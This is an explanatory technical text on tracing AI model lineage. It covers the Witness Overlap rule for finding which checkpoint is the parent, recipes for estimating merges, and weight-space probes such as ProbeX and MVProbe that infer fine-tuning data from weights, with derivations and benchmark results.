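*Witness Overlap* introduces a rule for predicting which of two checkpoints, A and B, is the parent. The rule requires a third checkpoint from the same family, the witness W, but no trend in the weights or trained detector. The investigator computes the weight changes from A to B and from A to W, then takes the cosine of the angle between them, called the overlap. The investigator then does the same from B, using the changes to A and to W. The checkpoint with the lower overlap is the predicted parent.

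Fine-tuning usually moves the weights of a parent's children in unrelated directions. The directions from one child to the parent and to another child are partly the same, because both involve undoing the first child's fine-tuning.

To see when the rule works, let the child's displacement from the parent be u and the witness's be v. Let ρ be the cosine between u and v, and let λ = ‖u‖ / ‖v‖ be their relative length. The overlap seen from the parent is simply ρ. From the child, the change that leads to the parent is −u and the change that leads to the witness is v − u. Taking ‖v‖ as the unit of length, so that ‖u‖ = λ and u · v = λρ, the overlap is

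−u · (v − u) / (‖u‖ ‖v − u‖) = (λ² − λρ) / (λ√(1 + λ² − 2λρ)) = (λ − ρ) / √(1 + λ² − 2λρ)

The rule is correct when this is greater than ρ. If ρ is negative, it always is, because the child's overlap is positive. If ρ is at least λ, it never is, because the child's overlap is zero or negative. Between these extremes, both sides are non-negative, so squaring them preserves the inequality:

(λ − ρ)² > ρ²(1 + λ² − 2λρ)

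Moving everything to one side and factoring gives

λ(1 − ρ²)(λ − 2ρ) > 0

The first two factors are positive unless the displacements are exactly parallel, so the condition is ρ < λ/2. This condition also gives the right answer in the two extreme cases.

If the displacements are at right angles and equally long, then ρ = 0 and λ = 1. The overlap is 0 from the parent and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 from the child, and the rule gives the right answer. If the child has moved only a tenth as far as the witness and the displacements are slightly aligned, with λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.06, the overlap is 0.06 from the parent and 0.04 from the child, so the rule gives the wrong answer, with the child identified as the parent.

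Geometrically, the parent, child and witness form a triangle, and a lower cosine means a wider angle. The wider of two angles in a triangle faces the longer side, so the parent has the wider angle exactly when the witness is further from the child than from the parent. For a single weight matrix, the rule picks whichever model is closer to the witness. In the second example, the witness is 1 unit from the parent and 0.999 from the child, so the rule picks the child.

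Real models have many matrices, so the method averages the overlaps across them. A second version of the score compares only the 16 strongest directions of each change. To find the root of a family, the method computes the overlap from each model to every pair of other members and chooses the model with the lowest average.

### Results on 16 language-model families

The main test in *Witness Overlap* covers 176 language-model checkpoints in 16 families, each with one base model and 7 to 14 derivatives. For each parent-child pair, the test uses each of the family's remaining derivatives in turn as a witness, which gives 1,542 decisions.

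| Method | Roots found, of 16 | Parent-child pairs oriented correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Witness, full cosine | 15 (93.8%) | 95.3% |
| Witness, 16 strongest directions | 16 (100%) | 93.5% |
| Lowest average distance to the family | 13 (81.3%) | not applicable |
| Smaller norm (Yu and Wang) | 3 (18.8%) | 76.9% |
| Kurtosis (Horwitz and colleagues) | 3 (18.8%) | 74.4% |

The norm and kurtosis rules do far worse at finding roots than at orienting pairs, partly because finding a root requires ordering the base correctly against every one of its derivatives. If a rule is right in 76.9% of comparisons and the comparisons are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 7% of the time. Random guessing would find one or two of the 16 roots. Kurtosis was especially weak for derivatives trained on human preferences or similar rewards, where it oriented 53.3% of pairs correctly, close to chance.

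The simple distance rule did better than either of them. Since the distances within a matrix determine its cosines, the further gain from the witness method must come from how it averages the cosines. No cosine can exceed 1, so no single matrix or distant witness can dominate the result.

The typical case in this collection is close to the favourable example. The median ρ was 0.0006 and the median λ was 1.0. Average overlap was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. Combining all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4% for the full cosine and 100% for the strongest directions. The method also found the root in all four vision-language model families and in four of the five image generator families.

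All 73 errors of the full cosine occurred where ρ was above λ/2, as the derivation predicts. Some involved a child that had barely changed. For one SmolLM2-135M derivative, several witnesses had displacements tens of thousands of times as long as its own, so an alignment of 0.0003 was enough to reverse the answer.

### When the witness is on the wrong side

Other errors point to a more basic limit. Suppose Alder is the parent, Birch is its child, and the witness, ClinicChat, descends from Birch. If the fine-tuning from Alder to Birch and from Birch to ClinicChat moved the weights equally far and at right angles, the overlap is 0.71 measured from Alder and 0 measured from Birch, so the rule wrongly identifies Birch as the parent. This happens because ClinicChat branched off from Birch and is therefore closer to it than to Alder.

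Removing the link between two models would split their family tree into two parts, and the witness shows which model is in its own part, not directly which is older. Treating that model as the parent is correct unless the witness descends from the child. With several witnesses, the average should usually give the right direction as long as most of the family is on the parent's side.

Most public families seem to have this shape. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped documented Hugging Face models and found that 79% belonged to groups of siblings with no children of their own. A heavily reused derivative is riskier, because if Birch became much more popular than Alder, most of the related models available for comparison could be Birch's descendants.

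The labels in the test of 16 families don't show some of these cases. They come from Hugging Face metadata and model descriptions, which often name the base and leave out a model in between, so a label may give the right root but the wrong immediate parent. Three preference-trained derivatives of Qwen2.5-0.5B, uploaded by different people, have displacements with a cosine of at least 0.9999 with one another, and they caused six of the 73 errors. All three probably started from the same intermediate model, perhaps Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Another two errors involve OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT, which the test treats as siblings although their names suggest that one came from the other.

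The method also requires the models to be grouped into a family first, for example with a distance or output test. It tolerates a small mistake in the grouping. It still found the root in all 22 trials in which one unrelated Llama-3-8B model was added to a Mistral-7B family, or one Mistral-7B model to a Llama-3-8B family.

The method cannot determine which checkpoint came first if a dispute involves only two related checkpoints and nobody can supply a third. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) instead infers the order from the models' outputs, using the fact that fine-tuning usually raises the probability a model assigns to its training text. This requires the fine-tuning data.

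### Siblings and chains

Two checkpoints known to be related may be siblings rather than parent and child. *Witness Overlap* uses the smaller of the two overlaps to distinguish these cases. When the displacements are equal in length and at right angles, a parent and child have overlaps of 0 and 0.71. Two siblings form an equilateral triangle with a third sibling as the witness, so both overlaps are 0.5. A cut-off between 0 and 0.5 would separate these ideal cases.

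Real families are less regular. The researchers chose the cut-off using 15 families, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each family. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on parent-child pairs and sibling pairs, was 82.4%, and the AUROC was 0.898. Using only the strongest directions lowered these to 68.6% and 0.780. For ClinicChat and the coding model, a "siblings" verdict would therefore be useful evidence but not enough to settle a dispute. Some of the apparent errors may again come from labels that omit an intermediate model.

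A similar calculation can put a series of checkpoints in order if the base is known. From each checkpoint, the investigator computes the overlap between the direction of the base and the direction of every other checkpoint in the chain, then averages the results. Take three rounds of fine-tuning with changes u₁, u₂ and u₃, equally long and at right angles:

| Checkpoint | Overlap with each of the other two | Average |
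|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.71, 0 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.82, 0.58 | 0.70 |

Later checkpoints score higher because returning to the base and returning to an earlier checkpoint both involve undoing the most recent training.

The researchers built five such chains by fine-tuning base models on exam questions, then chat conversations, then biomedical questions. The average score rose in the correct order in all five. Random scores would produce this result once in 7,776 attempts. But every chain used the same three datasets in the same order, so the test does not rule out that the data influenced the scores. In the ideal chain, the distance from the base would give the same order, since it grows from 1 to 1.41 to 1.73.

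### Quantization and pruning

The method still found the root of all three families after the researchers rounded every checkpoint to 8 bits per weight, which might be expected to blur these small differences. It also oriented all 37 parent-child pairs correctly when it used every witness, and made 97.0% of the decisions correctly with a single witness.

Rounding only the child's weights raised single-witness accuracy from 94.0% to 99.3% in five families. The rounding error affects both directions measured from the child but only one of those measured from the parent, so it increases the child's overlap. Random noise added to the child had the same effect. These tests show that the method tolerates damage to the child, but not that it works better on quantized models in general.

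Pruning all of the derivatives but not the base lowers accuracy. When the smallest 10% of the weights in every GPT-2 derivative were set to zero, single-witness accuracy fell to 53.3% for the full cosine and 77.8% for the strongest directions. With 50% removed, both fell to 17.8%, far below chance. This is probably because the derivatives still resemble their base, so pruning removes nearly the same weights from each and gives them all a large shared displacement. They then look like descendants of a common pruned model. Quantizing all the derivatives but not the base could have a similar effect, but neither quantization test included this case.

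### Merges and the limits of a tree

A method that always returns a tree must leave out at least one parent of every merged model. The atlas by Horwitz and colleagues instead uses a directed acyclic graph, in which a model can have several parents but can't be its own ancestor. The atlas covers about 63,000 models in 28 separate components, with more than 65,000 links. If every model had at most one parent, there would be fewer links than models, so at least 2,000 of the links must be to additional parents. Merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models.

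*Witness Overlap* tests whether the method can identify a base model as older than a merge of two of its derivatives. The method did so in 96% to 97% of decisions with one witness, and in at least 97.5% with all witnesses. The test doesn't cover the harder problem of identifying which derivatives were merged.

The rule can fail on that question even under ideal conditions. Suppose three siblings have equal displacements from the base, at right angles to each other, and somebody averages the first two. With the third as the witness, the overlap is 0 when measured from the merge and 0.5 when measured from the first sibling, so the rule wrongly identifies the merge as the first sibling's parent. Averaging cancels part of each sibling's change, which moves the merge back towards the base. *Stemma* reports a merge that was 0.00068 from the root, while its two parents were 0.00082 and 0.00161 away.

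An average of many siblings could be mistaken for the base. If ten siblings have equal displacements at right angles to one another, each is 1 unit from the true base but only 0.95 from the average of all ten. Someone could publish such an average to claim authorship of a family, and the witness rule would favour it if those siblings served as witnesses. *Witness Overlap* does not claim to withstand deliberate tampering.

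A merge's parents are easier to find by working out the recipe. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted sum of the parents' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, estimate the proportions by least squares, with the condition that they add up to 1. Without that condition, the estimate is unstable, because models from the same family have almost identical weights. With it, they can subtract the shared base x₀ from everything and fit

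y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

where y is the merge, the xᵢ are the candidate parents and the βᵢ are their proportions. Displacements from separate fine-tuning runs are nearly at right angles, so their contributions are easy to tell apart. If two candidates have displacements of (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the merge has (1.2, 0.8), the proportions are 0.6 and 0.4.

The recipe can also show which checkpoint came first. In the same example, the first candidate equals 1.67 times the merge minus 0.67 times the second candidate. Ordinary blending does not use negative proportions, so the merge is much more likely to have been made from the candidates than the reverse. This is not conclusive, since some people do subtract one model's fine-tuning from another.

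Bin Adil and Aamir checked their estimates against merges with published recipes. One merge varied the proportions from layer to layer, and the estimated and true curves had a correlation of 0.999. Another first discarded part of each parent's changes, and the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the published ones.

Recognising a merge is less certain than measuring one. Adding a second candidate nearly always improves the fit a little, even if the model wasn't made from it. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore measure how much the unexplained part shrinks compared with the best single parent. This figure is close to 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned, and about 0.25 for a sibling that isn't a merge at all. They classify a model as a merge above 0.30, so fine-tuning can bring a real merge close to the cut-off. The method also depends on the real parents being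 among the candidates, so an unpublished parent would leave the recipe incomplete.

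## Classifying checkpoints with learned probes

Comparing ClinicChat with Alder and Birch can establish its ancestry, but it can't reveal that the uploader fine-tuned it on hospital discharge letters. Fine-tuning on the letters changed the weights, but nobody knows in advance what such a change looks like. Researchers therefore collect many models whose training data they know, and train a classifier to predict the data from the weights. This is a form of weight-space learning, which is machine learning that takes the weights of other networks as input. A neural network that does this is called a metanetwork.

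### From simple statistics to metanetworks

Two studies from early 2020 showed how much a network's weights reveal about its training. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen et al., 2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen datasets, optimizers, types of starting weights and other settings, then trained further classifiers to predict these settings from the finished weights. On networks with the same architecture, the predictions were fairly accurate for five of six settings and poor only for batch size, the number of images per training step. A linear classifier that used only summary statistics of each layer predicted the dataset almost as well as a deep network did. The most useful statistics came from the first layer, whose filters detect edges and other simple features of the training images.

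In another test, Eilertsen and colleagues used only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network. The type of random initialization was easier to predict from these weights than the training dataset was. Initialization can therefore leave a stronger trace in the trained weights than the data does.

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 networks with 4,970 weights each. They computed seven statistics (the mean, the variance and five percentiles) separately for the weights and biases of each of the four layers. They predicted accuracy from these 56 numbers with an R² of 0.984 to 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Using all 4,970 weights instead gave a slightly lower R², from 0.970 to 0.989.

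Identifying the training data becomes harder as the number of possible sources grows. In *MLDS* (2021), the best classifier was up to 100% accurate at identifying which of five sources a small network had learned from. With 100 sources, the best result was 46%, compared with 1% for guessing.

Summary statistics discard the position of each weight. The full list of weights keeps the positions but depends on the arbitrary order of the hidden units. Later metanetworks were designed so that reordering a network's hidden units does not change the prediction. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that the first of these handled only simple feedforward networks. Others represented a network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight, which works for more architectures but needs a lot of memory.

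In *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026), the graph of a transformer with 85 million weights, about the size of the vision models in Model Jungle, has some 84,000 nodes. A metanetwork that compares every node with every other must handle about 7 billion pairs. Kozyra and Bronstein instead use one node for each group of units that shares an ordering, which reduces the number of nodes to 301. Their metanetwork completed training steps on networks with up to 355 million weights, while the graph methods ran out of memory. However, those large networks had random weights, so the test measured only the computing resources required. The method also doesn't yet support rotary embeddings, a common way for language models to represent word order.

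### Running the model on learned inputs

Another way to avoid the problem of unit order is to run the model. Its inputs and outputs keep the same order however somebody arranges the hidden units. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, use a set of learned inputs, called probes. They run each model f on the probes p₁ to pₖ and train a classifier C on all the outputs together:

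ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ))

One of their tests used small networks that each store one picture of a piece of clothing, returning the brightness at any point whose coordinates they are given. The task was to identify the type of clothing. With 128 probes, accuracy was 80.8% when the coordinates were learned directly and 85.6% when they were chosen at random. The learned probes had probably overfit the training models.

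Kahana and colleagues' solution, ProbeGen, produces all the probes with one shared generator, pᵢ = G(zᵢ), where each zᵢ is a short learned code. The generator has several layers but no nonlinear steps, which limits how closely the probes can adapt to particular models. This raised accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 74.5% for a graph metanetwork that also used 128 probes. On a set of small image classifiers, ProbeGen needed 3.4 billion arithmetic operations, while the graph metanetwork needed 94.6 billion.

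ProbeGen has two limitations for large repositories. Learning the probes requires running many complete models and calculating gradients through them, which takes a lot of compute when the models are large. Each output must also represent the same thing in every model. If one classifier's first output stands for "fox" and another's for "tractor", comparing the two numbers is of little use.

### What Model Jungle tests

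Earlier collections contained mostly small networks, each trained from its own random starting weights. Horwitz and colleagues built Model Jungle to resemble a public repository more closely. Its 14,000 models belong to five Model Trees, four of image classifiers and one of image generators.

The 4,000 image classifiers derive from four public base models, 1,000 from each. The bases are ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and three vision transformers: DINO, MAE and one trained with labels. For each derivative, Horwitz and colleagues picked 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned all the base's weights on them. They also randomly varied the training settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so the derivatives also differ in ways unrelated to their classes. Of each base's 1,000 derivatives, 700 are for training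 the metanetwork, 100 for choosing its settings and 200 for testing it.

The metanetwork predicts, for each of the 100 classes, whether the model's fine-tuning data included it. The label is the set of training classes, not the parent model. Knowing the parent doesn't help, because two models share 25 of their 50 classes on average whether or not they come from the same tree. Each class appears in about half of the models, so guessing is right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 85% means that 85 of the 100 predictions for a typical model are correct. The task is hard because each class makes up only 2% of a model's fine-tuning data.

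The other 10,000 models are LoRA adapters of rank 16 for versions 1.2 to 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Horwitz and colleagues trained each adapter on five to ten pictures from a single ImageNet category. Half of the adapters cover 200 categories, mostly animal breeds, with 25 adapters per category, and the other half cover 1,000 categories with five each. The metanetwork has to pick one category out of hundreds, so chance accuracy is far below 50%.

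### Why a shared starting point matters

Before building a metanetwork for Model Jungle, Horwitz and colleagues tested how much it helps if all the models start from the same weights. They set aside 50 CIFAR-100 classes and trained two groups of 500 models, each on a random 25 of those classes. In one group, every model started from the same network, which they had trained for a single pass on 25 other classes. In the other group, every model started from its own random weights. (The main text describes the models as small ResNets, but a figure caption calls them vision transformers.)

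A linear classifier then predicted each model's classes. It was 84.4% accurate for the models that shared a starting point and 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing, for the others.

As a simplified example, suppose fine-tuning on photographs of foxes raises one weight by 0.2. If this weight starts at 3.0 in every model, a cut-off of 3.1 identifies the models trained on foxes. If it starts at a random value between −5 and 5, no cut-off works, because the starting values vary by much more than 0.2. With different random starts, the unit that learns to respond to foxes may also be in a different position in each model.

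The models with shared starting weights had also all been trained a little beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether sharing untrained random weights would have been enough. Researchers who fit small networks to individual images or other signals already use shared starting weights for a similar purpose. *inr2action* (2026) calls this the standard way to give the fitted weights a common origin so that ordinary learning algorithms can work on them.

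Training on several trees at once reduced accuracy. Horwitz and colleagues made four trees in the same way and always tested on the first. With 350 training models from the first tree alone, accuracy was 84.4%. It fell to 75.2% when they added 350 models from a second tree and to 68.6% with a third, then rose to 72.4% with a fourth. Adding more models from the same tree, by contrast, improved accuracy. They therefore train a separate metanetwork, which they call an expert, for each tree.

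### How ProbeX works

The simplest expert is a linear classifier that uses one layer of the model. If Xᵢⱼ is the weight in row i and column j of the layer's matrix, the score for class k is

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼₖ Xᵢⱼ

The classifier needs a separate coefficient for every combination of weight and class. A 768 × 768 layer has 589,824 weights, so 100 classes require about 59 million coefficients, which the classifier must learn from only 700 models. Horwitz and colleagues say that a classifier for 1,000 Stable Diffusion categories typically needs 1.4 billion coefficients, twice the number of weights in Stable Diffusion.

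Their alternative, ProbeX, which they posted in October 2024, uses far fewer. Its probes are learned vectors that it multiplies by the weight matrix of one hidden layer, so it never runs the model. The full formula is

y = T Σₗ Mₗ σ(Vᵀ Xᵀ uₗ)

ProbeX computes it in five steps:

1. Multiply the transposed weight matrix Xᵀ by each probe uₗ. The result is a weighted sum of the rows of X, with the entries of uₗ as the weights.
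2. Multiply each result by Vᵀ, which shortens it to 128 numbers. All the probes share the same V.
3. Apply σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. Multiply each result by a small matrix Mₗ, which is different for each probe, and add up the products. This gives a single summary of the model.
5. Multiply the summary by T to get one score per class.

For a LoRA adapter, ProbeX multiplies B by A and uses the product as X. Training adjusts the probes and all the matrices together.

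Suppose X has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and there are two probes, u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (0, 1). Step 1 gives (2, 0) − (1, 3) = (1, −3) for the first probe and (1, 3) for the second. If V adds the two entries, step 2 gives −2 and 4, and step 3 changes −2 to 0. With M₁ = 0.5 and M₂ = 0.25, the summary is 0.5·0 + 0.25·4 = 1. If T is 2 for the class "fox", the score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88% that the training data included foxes.

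With 128 probes and a 768 × 768 layer, the probes and V each have 98,304 entries. The 128 small matrices have 128 × 128 entries each, or about 2.1 million in total, and T adds 12,800. The total is 2.3 million, about 4% of the linear classifier's 59 million.

Without σ, ProbeX would be a linear classifier whose coefficients have the form

Wᵢⱼₖ = Σₙₘₗ Tₖₙ (Mₗ)ₙₘ Vⱼₘ Uᵢₗ

where column l of U is the probe uₗ. This is a Tucker decomposition, a standard way of building a large three-dimensional table from smaller ones. The coefficients are no longer free to vary separately, so ProbeX has less scope to memorise accidental features of the training models. Including σ allows it to learn relationships that no linear classifier can express.

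To handle a mixture of trees, a router assigns each checkpoint to the tree with the nearest centre, and that tree's expert makes the predictions.

### Results for each tree

ProbeX outperformed the linear classifier in all four trees of image classifiers. The first three columns of results are from Horwitz and colleagues. The last is from Heo and colleagues, who reran ProbeX as a baseline for their extension of it, MVProbe.

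| Tree | Seven statistics per layer | Linear classifier | ProbeX | ProbeX, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 84.2% | 81.6% |
| DINO | 51.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| MAE | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Vision transformer trained with labels | 52.2% | 66.3% | 88.5% | 88.1% |

The replicated results are within three percentage points of the originals, so the finding does not depend on one group's implementation. Heo and colleagues also applied ProbeGen to single layers and found it less accurate than ProbeX in every tree, at 61.3% to 78.5%.

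The summary statistics that predicted accuracy well in small networks are nearly useless for the three vision transformers. Accurate and inaccurate networks can differ in the overall spread of their weights, but replacing foxes with tractors in the fine-tuning data probably changes which weights move without much effect on their overall distribution.

On Stable Diffusion adapters, most of ProbeX's improvement over the linear classifier came from using fewer coefficients, and σ added a little more. Horwitz and colleagues used 170 of the 200 categories for this comparison and held back the other 30 for a different test. The linear classifier picked the right category for 80.1% of the adapters, ProbeX without σ for 95.3%, and the full ProbeX for 97.3%.

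The restriction did not help in the set with 850 categories and only five adapters per category, where ProbeX was right 29.6% of the time and the linear classifier 38.2%. Heo and colleagues got 35.8% for ProbeX on the same set. All three figures are hundreds of times better than guessing.

ProbeX also depends on choosing a good layer. Horwitz and colleagues trained it on each layer separately and kept the layer that worked best on the validation models. The best layer differed between MAE and the vision transformer trained with labels, even though they have the same architecture. Heo and colleagues found that ProbeX did little better than chance on some layers. Training on one layer takes less than ten minutes on a small graphics card, but a vision transformer of this size has 72 large matrices, so trying them all could take up to 12 hours.

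Even the best accuracy in the table would produce many false alarms in a real repository, where few models were trained on any particular class. Suppose 20 of 1,000 checkpoints were fine-tuned on foxes, and ProbeX is right 88.5% of the time whether or not a checkpoint was trained on foxes. It would flag about 18 of the 20, but also about 113 of the other 980, so only 14% of the flagged checkpoints would have been trained on foxes. The probe is still useful for shortening a list of candidates, but a flag is weak evidence about any one checkpoint.

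### What a new tree requires

An expert works only for the tree it was trained on, which Horwitz and colleagues describe as ProbeX's main limitation. Each new base model needs a new expert, trained on many derivatives whose fine-tuning data is known. Without a cut-off distance, the router sends a checkpoint from an unknown tree to the wrong expert, which still produces 100 predictions.

An expert's predictions are also unreliable if someone has deliberately reordered the model's hidden units, because each probe has a fixed entry for each row. In the small example above, swapping the two rows of X changes the fox score from 2 to 3.

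The set of possible labels is also fixed. An expert trained on CIFAR-100 classes can output only those 100 labels, so it can't identify a model as trained on discharge letters. Horwitz and colleagues partly avoid this for Stable Diffusion by matching weights to text descriptions, which also lets users search for models by text. In preliminary experiments, this approach did not work on unseen classes for the image classifiers.

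Collecting labelled models to train on takes the most effort. Covering the 196 largest trees on Hugging Face with 700 models each would require 137,200. Existing derivatives could supply some of them, but few have a declared training dataset. For most trees, somebody would have to fine-tune hundreds of models to get the training data for an expert. Training the expert then takes less than ten minutes per layer.

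## Adding second-order views and subtracting the base model

ProbeX predicts a checkpoint's fine-tuning data from learned combinations of one layer's weights. Two methods published in 2026 improve on it. MVProbe, published by Heo and colleagues in May, adds further kinds of combination. *The Reference Matters*, by Shin, Lee and colleagues, keeps MVProbe's design but subtracts the base model's weights before probing. To do this, the investigator must first group the checkpoints by Model Tree, for example by clustering their weights.

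### What one set of probes misses

Let X be a layer's weight matrix with m rows and n columns, and let U be a matrix whose r columns are learned probes. The product XU measures how far each row of X points in the direction of each probe. (ProbeX multiplies from the other side, but the argument is the same.)

Suppose the only probe is U = (1, 0)ᵀ. Let the weight matrix X₁ have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let X₂ have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). X₁U and X₂U both equal (1, 0)ᵀ, because U multiplies the second column by zero and the matrices differ only in that column. A classifier that receives only XU therefore cannot distinguish them.

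The column Gram matrix XᵀX holds the inner products between all pairs of columns. It has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) for X₁, and rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) for X₂. Multiplying these matrices by the same probe gives (1, 0)ᵀ and (1, 1)ᵀ, so the second column now affects the result.

Heo and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever the probes cover fewer than n directions. In that case, some direction w is at right angles to every probe, so wᵀU = 0. Choose a direction v that the probes can detect and any non-zero vector a, and let X₁ = avᵀ and X₂ = a(v + w)ᵀ. Then

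X₂U = avᵀU + awᵀU = avᵀU = X₁U

but

X₂ᵀX₂U − X₁ᵀX₁U = ‖a‖² w(vᵀU) ≠ 0

With 128 probes and 768 columns, XU misses at least 640 independent directions. The theorem does not show that those directions matter in practice. The probes are trained to be useful for the task, so the directions they miss may contain little information about the fine-tuning data.

### The four views in MVProbe

MVProbe gives its classifier four products, each with its own set of 128 learned probes. W here is one of these sets, not a weight matrix. The table shows the results for the two matrices above if every set contains only the probe (1, 0)ᵀ.

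| View | What it measures | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XU | Each row's match to the probes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| XᵀV | Each column's match to the probes | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| XXᵀW | Each row's similarity to a mixture of rows | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| XᵀXZ | Each column's similarity to a mixture of columns | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

XU and XᵀV are first-order views, because each entry is a weighted sum of weights. The other two are second-order views, which use products of pairs of weights. In this example, XᵀV already separates the matrices, so XU's failure to separate them is not in itself a reason to use Gram matrices. Heo and colleagues prove a similar theorem for XᵀV. Second-order views also cannot separate some matrices, such as X and −X, which have the same Gram matrices.

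Computing the Gram matrices in full would take many multiplications, about 453 million for XXᵀ alone in a 768 × 768 layer. MVProbe instead computes XᵀW and then multiplies X by the result, which gives the same answer because matrix multiplication is associative. Each step takes mnr multiplications, or about 75 million. All four views together take 6mnr, so the total still grows as O(mnr), in proportion to the size of the layer and the number of probes.

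Heo and colleagues count 537 million operations for MVProbe and 97 million for ProbeX, both including the classifier. One pass through the training models took only slightly longer with MVProbe, 1.375 seconds compared with 1.278, because graphics cards run these multiplications in parallel. Memory use increased more, from an average of 540 MiB with ProbeX to 2,172 MiB with MVProbe for the vision transformers.

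### Why the views need standardizing

First-order and second-order views respond differently to the size of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles XU but quadruples XXᵀW. For a matrix of independent random weights with standard deviation σ, and probes of length 1, Heo and colleagues calculate that the expected squared length of XXᵀW divided by that of XU is

σ² n(n + m + 1) / m

For a 768 × 768 layer, the ratio is 1,537σ². That is about 15 if σ is 0.1 and 0.6 if σ is 0.02, so the imbalance depends on the model.

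MVProbe therefore standardizes each view for each model, subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. This improved accuracy in 89.2% of the 325 layers that Heo and colleagues tested, by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

Balancing the views can't be the whole explanation, because dividing each view by its length also makes them equal in size, yet average accuracy across the four trees was 73.4% with this method and 85.9% with standardization. Dividing by length may do worse because it makes the entries too small for the classifier to train well at the same settings. In a view with 98,304 entries and a length of 1, a typical entry is only about 0.003.

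### What each view contributes

Heo and colleagues tested MVProbe on the four trees of image classifiers in Model Jungle, where the task is to predict which 50 of 100 classes each model was fine-tuned on. They call the vision transformer trained with labels SupViT. They also gave ProbeX four times its usual number of probes to match MVProbe's total of 512.

| Method | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
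|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX with 512 probes | 87.2% | 90.3% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| XU only | 90.4% | 89.1% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Both first-order views | 91.2% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 76.0% |
| Both second-order views | 90.2% | 92.0% | 80.6% | 75.8% |
| All four views (MVProbe) | 92.2% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 78.3% |

Using all four views together gave the best results in every tree. But XU alone, with 128 probes, beat the enlarged ProbeX in three of the four trees. Some of MVProbe's advantage must therefore come from how it processes a view, such as by standardization, rather than from having more views.

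The ResNet result is also hard to explain with blind spots. The layer that Heo and colleagues used has 256 columns, so 512 probes are enough to cover every direction and recover the whole matrix from XU. The enlarged ProbeX still scored five points lower than MVProbe.

To look for blind spots more directly, Heo and colleagues took layers where ProbeX did little better than chance and measured how well each view separated pairs of models that shared many training classes from pairs that shared few. The second-order views had a higher AUROC than XU for DINO (0.758 against 0.559), but a lower one for ResNet, SupViT and MAE. These figures are probably noisy, because two random sets of 50 classes rarely overlap enough to count as similar.

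MVProbe is less sensitive than ProbeX to the choice of layer, and beat it on 311 of 327 layers. Heo and colleagues also report that accuracy in the vision transformers was highest in late layers, but Shin and colleagues found that it peaked near the middle of the network when they put the layers in their real order. The results differ because, as Shin and colleagues point out, Model Jungle lists layers alphabetically. Blocks 10 and 11, the network's last two, come straight after block 1 and were therefore included in the "early" group.

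### Subtracting the base

Every derivative in a Model Tree has a weight matrix X = X₀ + D, where X₀ is the base's weight matrix and D is the displacement. Subtracting one derivative of a base from another cancels X₀ and leaves the difference between their displacements.

In the layers that Shin and colleagues used, the average derivative differed from its base by only 1.6% to 4.0% of the base's length. A probe of the raw weights therefore produces a large response that is nearly the same for every model in the tree, plus a small part that differs. Suppose three derivatives give responses of 100.2, 99.9 and 100.4. Subtracting the base's response of 100 leaves 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, which makes the differences easier to see.

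The displacement probe, or DSProbe, applies this to all four views. The first-order views become DU and DᵀV. For the second-order views, DSProbe subtracts the base's Gram matrices from the derivative's:

XᵀX − X₀ᵀX₀ and XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ

These are not the Gram matrices of D. Expanding the column version gives

XᵀX − X₀ᵀX₀ = X₀ᵀD + DᵀX₀ + DᵀD

If a single weight rises from 3 to 3.1, the Gram displacement is 9.61 − 9 = 0.61. If the weight falls to 2.9, the displacement is 8.41 − 9 = −0.59. The Gram matrix of D would be 0.01 in both cases, so it would not show whether the weight rose or fell.

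### The link to feature learning

Shin and colleagues chose Gram displacements because of a result about how training changes a network's features, the internal quantities that its layers compute. The result is from *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks* (Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026). Each entry of XᵀX measures how similarly two of a layer's inputs affect its output, and Cha and colleagues studied how a training step changes these similarities.

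They compare a real step, which changes the layer's weights, with an imaginary one that changes its input h directly. Suppose z = Xh, and let g be the gradient of the loss L (the error that training reduces) with respect to z. The chain rule gives

∇_X L = ghᵀ and ∇_h L = Xᵀg

With a learning rate γ, the real step changes X to X − γghᵀ, and the imaginary step changes h to h − γXᵀg. Multiplying out, both XᵀX and hhᵀ change by

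−γ(Xᵀghᵀ + hgᵀX)

plus terms in γ², which are tiny when the learning rate is small. The change in the weights' Gram matrix therefore shows how the layer's inputs would have to change to reduce the loss.

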